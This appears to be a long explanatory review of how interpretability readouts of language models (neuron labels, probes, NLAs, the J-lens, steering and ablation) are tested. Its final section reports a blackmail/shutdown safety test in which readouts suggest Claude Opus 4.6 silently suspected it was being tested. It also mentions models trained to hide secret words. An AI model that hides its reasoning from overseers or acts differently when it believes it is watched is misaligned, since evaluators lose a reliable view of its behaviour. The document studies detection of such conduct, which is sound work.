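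FVE can also stay almost the same while the claims become more accurate. The researcher who replaced the specifics in the Qwen3.6-27B descriptions then added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the source text. Over 800 further steps, the share of names and numbers found in the source rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419.

Lek and colleagues warn that training on the source text would bias descriptions away from what the activation alone reveals. Such training also helps only with claims that someone can check against the text, and all the error rates above concern claims of this kind. If an NLA describes a model as planning to deceive the user, the prompt may contain no words to check that description against.

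## Does the description tell us anything the prompt would not?

If a prompt is about Korean history and the readout mentions Korean history, the readout may be right, but anyone who read the prompt would already know the topic. One way to test whether a description adds anything is to check whether predictions made with it are better than predictions made without it.

Predictions can succeed for reasons unrelated to the description. A reader may guess the answer from the prompt or know it beforehand, and a trained probe may have memorised it. Researchers need a separate control for each possibility.

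### Simulating a neuron from its label

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write labels, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They tested the labels with *simulation scoring*. A second model, the simulator, receives a label and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

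Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels. The researchers treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that fits the label and on no others. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label.

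On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the texts that fitted their labels (a precision of 0.64), and only 50% of the texts they responded to fitted the labels (a recall of 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

The labels' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. But among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

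Bad labels can get high simulation scores because of how Bills and colleagues chose the texts. They used ten per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron does not respond to "2001".

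### Scores that miss bad labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 existing methods into one framework and proposes two sanity checks for the scores they use. The Missing Labels Test checks whether a score falls when a label leaves out some of the texts it should cover, and the Extra Labels Test checks whether it falls when a label covers texts it shouldn't. Many common scores fail at least one test.

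A made-up example shows why. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 10 texts in a collection of 1,000 that mention an animal, and 0 on the rest. Five of the ten mention dogs, and another ten texts mention cars. We can score three labels in four ways:

| Score | "Animals" | "Dogs" | "Animals or cars" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of active texts that fit the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average activation on texts that fit, minus the average on the rest | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
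| AUC: chance that a text that fits has a higher activation than one that doesn't (ties count half) | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Correlation over all 1,000 texts | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The share of active texts that match the label is the same for "animals or cars" as for the right label, because it leaves out inactive texts. The difference in averages and the AUC barely change for "dogs", because the five other animal texts are grouped with nearly a thousand inactive ones. The correlation drops for both wrong labels, but this depends on using all the texts. With five top texts and five random ones, as in the original simulation scoring, "animals or cars" would get a perfect correlation about 95% of the time.

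*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that simulation is still the most widely used automatic test. It sorts the alternatives into tests on inputs, tests of how a feature affects the output, comparisons of label wording, and human ratings. Its main criticism of simulation is that the simulator is also an opaque language model, so a high score may be due to the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than to the label.

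### Good labels for an untrained network

A label can pass all of these tests without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. These SAEs often had reconstruction and label scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

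A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE may well find a direction that is active whenever the text contains "blue". The label "the word 'blue'" would be true and would predict the direction's activity very well, but we would learn from it about the text rather than about anything the network had inferred from the text.

Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, along with scores for how abstract a feature is. They don't conclude that SAE features are useless. This seems right to me, because a direction that responds to sarcasm in many wordings would be much harder to explain away than one that responds to "blue". Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps also matched random Pythia models, and in both cases a score means little until we know what an untrained network would get.

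### Control tasks for probes

A probe raises a similar problem because it is trained on labelled examples. If it identifies nouns with 97% accuracy, the activations may encode whether a word is a noun, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns.

A *control task* measures how much a probe can memorise. Researchers assign each word to an arbitrary class, such as "cat" to class A, "table" to class B and "run" to class A. They then train the same kind of probe to predict the classes. No rule connects the words in a class, so the probe can do well only by memorising each word's class. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues include control tasks and selectivity in their survey of probing.

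Suppose a simple probe scores 96% on nouns and 70% on the control task, while a more powerful one scores 97% and 93%. The powerful probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points, compared with 26 for the simple probe. I would trust the simple probe more as evidence that the activations themselves distinguish nouns.

Huang and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. They also trained probes to detect the concept in a label from the activity of several neurons at once. The probes had an average F1 of 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were closest to the concept, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. Single neurons without a probe scored 0.56 when chosen by label and 0.00 when chosen at random. Training a probe on more neurons therefore raised the score but reduced the advantage of choosing neurons by their labels from 0.56 to 0.04.

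### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can also test whether explanations help a person predict a model's answers to new questions, a property called *simulatability*. They sometimes replace the person with another model, which is much cheaper.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested simulatability with yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking. It avoided questions with objective answers because a text can help us predict those answers without containing any information about the model. For example, if a model is good at calculus, a calculus textbook will help us predict its answers to calculus questions.

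GPT-4 made the predictions. For each test question, it received the model's answers to the ten most similar training questions, with or without explanations of those answers. It never received an explanation of the answer it had to predict, since that could reveal the answer. The test questions included details that appeared nowhere in the training questions, so copying the closest example wasn't enough.

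The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: similar questions with different answers, the model's own account of its reasoning, and two measures of which words in the question mattered. They measured how far GPT-4's predicted probabilities were from the model's, with 0 meaning a perfect match. No kind of explanation helped consistently. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With them, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

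GPT-4 did predict better when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be correct, so it could use a good explanation. Its results broadly, but not always, agreed with human evaluations. The models are old, and none of the four kinds of explanation describes an activation in words, so this isn't evidence against current readouts. But any test of a readout should include a comparison with no explanation.

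### Tests with known answers

Researchers can sometimes design a prompt so that they know one thing an activation should encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tests for their NLAs. A test might check for a trait of the user, such as gender or occupation, that can be inferred from the conversation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another test, in which the prompt contains about 30 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks either the correct option every time or an incorrect one every time, and the description should reveal which.

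Scores rose over training in all five tests, but not always by much. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, accuracy on a classification test went from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the chosen activation may not contain the missing information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words.

They also acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all five tests. They therefore use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, especially during a training run, and not to show that NLAs reveal something other methods can't. That use is reasonable, but the distinction matters if someone quotes the 86% as evidence that an NLA can read a model's thoughts. If a reader with the prompt would score, say, 95%, the NLA would only have narrowed the gap from 12 points to 9.

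A gain of 3 points is also small compared with the shifts of about 10 points in the researchers' activation oracles when a question was reworded. In one version of a question, the researchers asked "Why did the assistant answer with this?" In another, they asked whether the assistant answered that way out of ethical concern. The second version mentions a possible reason, so an oracle could just agree with it. A reader without the activation could do the same, so researchers should test both with every wording and report the range of results.

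### Taking the activation away

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that these tests lack. They call information *privileged* if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

The study covered two ways of turning activations into words. *Patchscopes* inserts one activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets a model continue it, with no extra training. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer, much as an activation oracle does. In the main experiments, the model that read the activations was a copy of the model that produced them, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

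The questions came from earlier studies of these methods and covered six subjects, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activation. On Llama, LIT and the baseline were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. On Ministral, the baseline was right 68% of the time, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question and only one had to be correct.

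Next, they checked whether LIT could have worked by recovering the text. They trained a separate Llama model to reconstruct the input from the activations in layer 15, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstructed text. Its average accuracy over the six subjects was again about 64%. The questions therefore can't rule out that LIT works by recovering the text, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

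### Whose knowledge is it?

A language model that reads activations can get the right answer without privileged information, either by recovering the text or by using its own knowledge. If we ask it about the currency of the United States, "dollar" could come from the reader or from the model being read.

Li and colleagues separated the two with facts that the target model knew and the readers did not. They invented people and their attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained the target on the people's biographies and interviews. The target learned the facts, but Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on all six attributes.

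The reverse test used a reader trained on facts about the invented people and a target that wasn't. A readout based only on information in the target should have scored zero. LIT was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24–50%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the readers' own training seems to have supplied others.

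The zeros are harder to interpret because either the readers may have been unable to read the facts, or the activations may not have contained them yet. Li and colleagues tested only layers 1 to 15, and a model might retrieve a person's favourite food in a later layer. They also used fairly small models and didn't test NLAs.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with NLAs. The researchers trained three copies of a model to each hint at a different secret word without saying it. They gave all three copies the same text and read their activations with an NLA trained on the original model. The NLA gave a different answer for each copy. A reader with only the text could not tell the copies apart, so recovering the text can't explain the differences.

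This control is strong because it is simple. It shows that some readouts carry information that isn't in the prompt, at least when someone has trained the model to have a secret. It doesn't show how well such planted traits represent the ones auditors worry about.

### What the prompt leaves open

A readout can beat a reader of the prompt only on claims that the prompt doesn't settle. Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of claim:

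- Claims about the input, such as "the text mentions a king"
- Claims about what the activation holds, such as "this encodes a plan to rhyme with 'rabbit'"
- Claims about the whole process, such as what the model intends

Researchers can easily check claims about the input, but we need a readout least for those claims. Most tests with known answers check claims of this kind, since the known answer comes from the prompt.

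Whether a prompt settles a claim in practice also depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a text reveals but that a model can't report well. They used the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about each fact in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

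This is good evidence that an NLA can bring out information that a model has but doesn't normally report, though it doesn't show that the information was missing from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone, so the NLA for Qwen3-8B would add little on these questions for an auditor who can use Opus 4.8. For an audit of the strongest model, however, no stronger reader is available, so a weak reader may be a fair baseline.

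The NLA's long training in writing useful descriptions could also explain the improvement, because the Qwen3-8B that read the text had only a prompt. A stronger baseline would be a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write similar descriptions directly from the text. If those descriptions helped as much, the benefit would come from the training and not from the activations.

More NLA training won't necessarily help either. Bazzani and Mossing's scores for the period of a book rose early in training, then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. They point out that an NLA could get a good reconstruction score by repeating the original text word for word. Training might therefore favour descriptions that contain more of what we could already read in the prompt.

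They also devised a test whose answer isn't in the prompt but can still be checked. Qwen3-8B is given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with an incorrect option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, the researchers remove the mark and ask again. A judge then has to tell from the NLA's description alone whether the mark caused the wrong answer. The judge's task therefore concerns what the model would have done without the mark, whereas in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version it concerns which options had marks.

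Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changes to the NLA that raised most other scores didn't help. This may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study with a similar result, in which Karvonen and colleagues used several methods based on activations, including NLAs, to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the methods did better than a reader with only the transcript.

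### Subtracting the baseline

Li and colleagues' results for LIT on Llama show how much a readout's score can change once we subtract what a reader gets from the prompt alone:

| Question | LIT | Prompt only | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | −3 points |
| The country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | −13 |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | +7 |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | +8 |
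| The company that makes a product | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| The constellation a star is in | 41% | 43% | −2 |
| *Average of these six* | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| An invented person's country, when names fit countries | 72% | 36% | +36 |
| The same, with the countries shuffled | 3% | 2% | +1 |
| The same, with invented names and countries | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Subtracting the baseline's score from LIT's 64% average leaves no gain. The two gains for athletes are statistically significant, so LIT may have found something there. However, an answer counted as right only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LIT had learned to answer briefly, while the baseline tended to give longer answers, so the gains may just reflect a difference in style.

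Subtracting the baseline's score isn't enough by itself to show that LIT read a person's country from the activations. LIT's 36-point gain came from data in which people had names typical of their countries, and it almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the countries. LIT probably guessed from the names, as the baseline did, but gave its guesses in a form that the scoring accepted. A fair baseline therefore needs similar training and the same limits on its answers.

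A difference of zero can mislead too, because the two readers may be right about different questions. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both are right on 54, only the readout is right on 10, only the prompt-only reader on 10, and neither on 26. Each scores 64%, but someone who always knew which one to believe would score 74%. Auditors normally have the prompt, so the most useful test is to give one reader the prompt, give an identical reader the prompt and the description, and see how much better the second one does.

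## Does changing what is described change what the model does?

A description can be true, and can add to what we can learn from the prompt, yet be about information the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (x, y). x is 1 when the text is in Spanish and −1 when it is in French, but every later layer multiplies x by zero. A probe can read the language from x with perfect accuracy, but changing x has no effect on what the model does.

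Real models carry unused information too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish several claims about a model that need different evidence. The rhyming examples here are made up:

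| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activation carries the information | It encodes a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" | A readout or probe can recover the plan |
| The model uses the information | The plan affects the rhyme | Changing the plan changes the rhyme |
| The information has a particular role | The model picks the rhyme first, then finds words that lead up to it | Changing the plan also changes the earlier words, but not unrelated ones |
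| Several roles fit together in a particular way | One part picks the rhyme and another keeps the rhythm | Interventions on each part have the effects that this arrangement predicts |

Interchange interventions test whether a network uses the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers can test a readout in a similar way, by changing what it describes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

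### Rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme before it started the second line. The researchers tested this by editing the description:

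1. They replaced the words connected with the rhyme. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original text and the edited text into two activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second to get a difference, Δ.
4. They rescaled Δ, added it to the real activation at the line break, and let Opus write the second line.

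The last step uses this formula, in which α sets the strength:

h′ = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

For example, suppose the real activation is (0, 5), and the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.8) for the original text and (1, 0.5) for the edited text. Then Δ is (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5. With α = 0.5, we add a vector of length 2.5 in the same direction, (2, −1.5), and get (2, 3.5).

Once α reached 0.5, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

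The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, rescaled to the original length. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed.

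Direct replacement is the more demanding test because adding Δ leaves in place everything the description missed. The formula also scales Δ to the same length however little the edit changed the reconstruction, so even a trivial edit is applied at full strength. The failure on Opus suggests that the description and its reconstruction left out something that mattered, but it doesn't show that the description was false.

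Another problem is that adding Δ might make "mouse" a more likely ending even if Opus had planned nothing. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor's output comes from the state of a layer after the reconstructor reads a fixed prompt containing the description. Δ is therefore roughly the difference between reading about a mouse and reading about a rabbit.

### Reward to penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because the edit doesn't name the new behaviour. A line of code in the system prompt gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the code and nearly always gave an even one with it. Opus never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did.

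The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the ">" that closes the reward tag. They averaged the resulting differences and added the average at that one token. They did this ten times with new descriptions each time. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

Opus seems to have inferred a consequence from the edit, since "penalty" doesn't by itself suggest odd numbers. This is better evidence than the mouse rhyme that the description captured something that influenced the choice. But the random vector is a weak control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which uses the same kind of control, notes that random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the direction under test. They will be nearly perpendicular to most other meaningful directions too. A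 larger effect than a random vector's therefore shows that general disruption isn't the cause, but many other negative-sounding edits might also have worked. A better control would make the same edit to a description of an unrelated text.

Small details of the prompt could also change whether Opus gave odd or even numbers. The researchers call the experiment a toy setting and report that it didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API. I think it shows that such an edit can work, but not how often.

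*VERS* (2026) compares two ways of steering the small model Qwen3-1.7B. One uses a single fixed direction made by editing NLA descriptions, and the other uses a direction computed without an NLA, from the difference between average activations. If the second direction steers the model just as well, successful steering is weak evidence that the NLA's description was right.

### Spanish to French

The J-lens allows a more precise edit, because each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction. To swap two words, researchers measure how much of each direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

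h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two words' directions, c holds the amount of each, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French" ends up with 1 of "Spanish" and 5 of "French".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it passages whose language was obvious but never named, together with a task, and made the swap at the tokens of the question:

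| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

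Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every condition. An auditor who saw the word could correctly say that the activation encoded the language, but would be wrong to infer that this encoding kept Claude writing in Spanish.

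The experiment shows that Claude didn't need this particular representation to continue the text. Claude must use some information about the language to continue in it, but the swap affected only two directions, and only at the question, so Claude could have relied on other directions or gone back to the passage itself. Similarly, line lengths appeared in the J-lens only when Claude had to report them, and Claude didn't need that representation to place line breaks. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its reported length from 46 to 65, but a similar swap didn't move its line breaks.

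Swaps can also change the result of a chain of reasoning, as with the spider's legs. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. Swapping that step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that Claude identifies the animal first and then uses it. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", swapping the animals would insert the answer directly, and both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

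The researchers also found directions for intermediate steps without using the J-lens, and split each one into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers blocked its effect on the relevant J-lens directions later on. This is another reason not to rely on FVE, since a description could account for most of an activation's variance and still omit the small part that determines the answer.

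### Removing the words

Gurnee and colleagues then removed J-lens directions instead of swapping them. They deleted the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers, but kept those for words Claude was already likely to output next, since deleting them might only stop it from stating an answer it had worked out.

The damage varied across 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a given text about as well as before. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks such as translation, summarising, writing sonnets and answering questions that require intermediate steps.

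Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. It could partly be a difference in format, because the tasks Claude could still do let it choose from a few options or copy from a text. The results on school maths problems are more convincing. Deleting the directions hurt Claude's performance much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, as we would expect if those directions had been holding the intermediate steps.

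*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used the directions for unrelated words as a control, which is better than using random directions. On three open models, deleting the direction for the concept a question was about changed 28–39% of the answers, while deleting the direction for an unrelated word changed none.

### What other researchers could reproduce

Neel Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several of the J-lens experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda describes the results in the last part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned.

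| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
| --- | --- |
| Reading and swapping a concept when the prompt is in another language | Held |
| Tests involving typos | Held |
| Finding associated concepts | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because the dataset accepted only one answer per question |
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
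| Swapping the intermediate step in factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks the factual questions may have been too easy and may have involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He tentatively attributes the two failures to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. He is still persuaded by the overall evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens reads imperfectly. He expects the imperfections to matter more for interventions than for reading, because steering with a J-lens direction also adds the direction's errors to the activation.

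His list doesn't include the Spanish-to-French test, but *JLence*, one person's reproduction that has not been peer reviewed, includes it for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The swap changed the language the models named, but it also made them continue the passage in French. Removing J-lens directions was no more selective than removing random ones. On the largest model, multi-step reasoning performance fell by 36% without the J-lens directions and by 32% without the random ones.

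The project's author thinks the selectivity may appear only in much larger models. The methods also differed, since the test on the largest model removed a fixed set of directions instead of the most active ones at each position. Either model size or method could explain the results, so it is too early to assume that a J-lens word plays the same limited role in other models as "Spanish" did in Sonnet 4.5.

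### Complete and minimal circuits

Ablation is also the usual way to test circuits. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour on its own and still leave out parts that the model relies on, so researchers use two further tests:

- A circuit is *complete* if removing any set of its parts affects the circuit and the full model about equally.
- A circuit is *minimal* if every part matters, at least once some of the other parts are gone.

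Write F(C) for the score of circuit C when everything outside it is ablated, F(M) for the score of the full model, and C \ K for the circuit without the parts in K. Then:

Complete: for every set K of parts of C, F(C \ K) ≈ F(M \ K)

Minimal: for every part v of C, there is a set K of other parts for which F(C \ K) and F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) clearly differ

Suppose attention heads A and B can each produce the right answer alone. A circuit that contains only A scores 100%, as the full model does. But if we remove A from both, the circuit's score falls to 0% while the full model still scores 100% because it has B, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either head lowers the score once the other is gone, even though removing just one changes nothing. Adding a third head that never affects the answer would make the circuit non-minimal.

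Testing every subset of a circuit's parts soon becomes impractical as the circuit grows. A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so researchers can usually test only some of them.

The scores also depend on what "removing" a part means. Suppose a component always outputs a number between 9 and 11, and the next step fails if that number is below 8. Setting the output to zero makes the next step fail, so the component looks essential, but setting it to its average of 10 does no harm, so the component looks irrelevant. The first result shows that the model needs a number of about that size, and the second shows that it doesn't use the variation between inputs.

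Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fred Zhang and Nanda in which the results of activation patching varied with how the researchers corrupted the input and measured the effect. For this reason, Hu and colleagues treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for any claim about a mechanism. A report that a circuit is complete should therefore specify the ablation and ideally show that the result holds under a different one.

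### Parts that compensate

A model may be using something even if removing it has no effect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives an example from Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Deleting one word's direction during the second pass changed none of the answers, because later passes recomputed the deleted content. When the researchers deleted ten directions, later passes couldn't fully restore what was missing. Testing only the single deletion could have made the information in the second pass look useless.

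Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's finding that later components in ordinary transformers can also partly compensate for ablated attention heads, to a degree that varies by input.

Interventions can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so the immediate effect is a poor measure of what the silenced region itself contributes.

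### Pathways that were dormant

Patching can even make a model use a pathway that it doesn't normally use, a possibility Makelov and colleagues raised about distributed alignment search. Take the activation (x, y) again, where x records the language but doesn't affect later layers. Suppose y does affect them, and a negative y makes the model write in French, but y is always 0 on ordinary inputs.

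A Spanish text produces the activation (1, 0) and a French text produces (−1, 0). Someone proposes that the model stores the language along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and tests this by replacing the diagonal part of the Spanish activation with that of the French one. The two activations differ by (−2, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (−1, −1). Adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), and the model switches to French.

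The test wrongly suggests that the model uses the language information in the diagonal direction. That information is in x, which has no effect on the output. The patch worked because it also changed y, which affects the output but never carries the language, to a value that no ordinary input produces. Patching x and y separately would expose the mistake, since neither patch would change the output. In a real network, it is much harder to know how to split a direction into parts.

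### Steering with the wrong description

Steering can also succeed when the description behind it is false. Suppose Opus gave even numbers only because the word "even" was prominent in its activations, and it did not represent a reward at all. Adding a "penalty" direction might still make it avoid whatever was prominent, so it would switch to odd numbers, just as it would if the description were true.

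Two interventions on the same directions can also have different effects, as Nanda's team found in Qwen. They noticed that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the team subtracted the tokens' directions strongly enough, Qwen was more likely to miss the pun and list the health benefits of eggs, but deleting the directions had little effect. Nanda thinks the tokens probably help Qwen interpret such sentences, but warns that it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model.

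Hu and colleagues recommend a more specific test, in which researchers state what operation a component performs, then predict which effects should follow, where and when they should appear, and what should stay the same. For the reward experiment, one could change the code so that even numbers lose points. If Opus represents the reward, it should now give odd numbers without any steering, but if it only responds to the word "even", it should still give even ones.

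A rhyming example from Gurnee and colleagues comes close to this standard. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the J-lens before the model began the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" there changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as it should if the model chooses a rhyme and then writes towards it. A simple push towards saying "light" would explain that change less easily. However, planned rhymes were among the results Nanda's team couldn't reproduce on Qwen.

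## How are readouts tested when the truth cannot be observed?

In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Opus didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. Yet the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

If Opus did suspect a test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real case. But nobody can observe the suspicion to check the description, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Researchers have instead tested such descriptions by varying the conditions that should affect the suspicion, checking whether other methods agree, and training models to have secrets that the researchers already know.

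### Making a test seem more or less likely

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how likely Opus should be to suspect a test, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match. They took 50 random tokens from Opus's response in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as "aware" if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. It was difficult to distinguish such references from remarks about a task's format or subject, but two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

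| What they changed | How | Effect on measured awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kind of transcript | Compared 16 evaluations with real use of Claude | Above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, low in real use |
| Opus's activations | Added or subtracted a direction made from a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't | Rose with addition and fell with subtraction on all six evaluations tried |
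| The realism of the prompt | Had Claude rewrite the user's messages to sound more natural | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations tried, with several differences small enough to be noise |

One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab and wanted help with the result.

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, Opus never mentioned a test in its responses. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where it mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts. The NLA therefore seems to detect something that Opus doesn't say.

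However, the method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is close to the 5% threshold. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% might not differ from ordinary use. The larger results are harder to explain this way. Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

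### Why 26% is not a level of belief

The 26% figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, so it doesn't measure how sure Opus was of being in a test or how often it suspected one. Suppose 1 description in 100 mentions a test, at random places in every transcript. The method would flag about 40% of transcripts with 50 tokens sampled from each, and about 87% with 200 tokens, even though the model was the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

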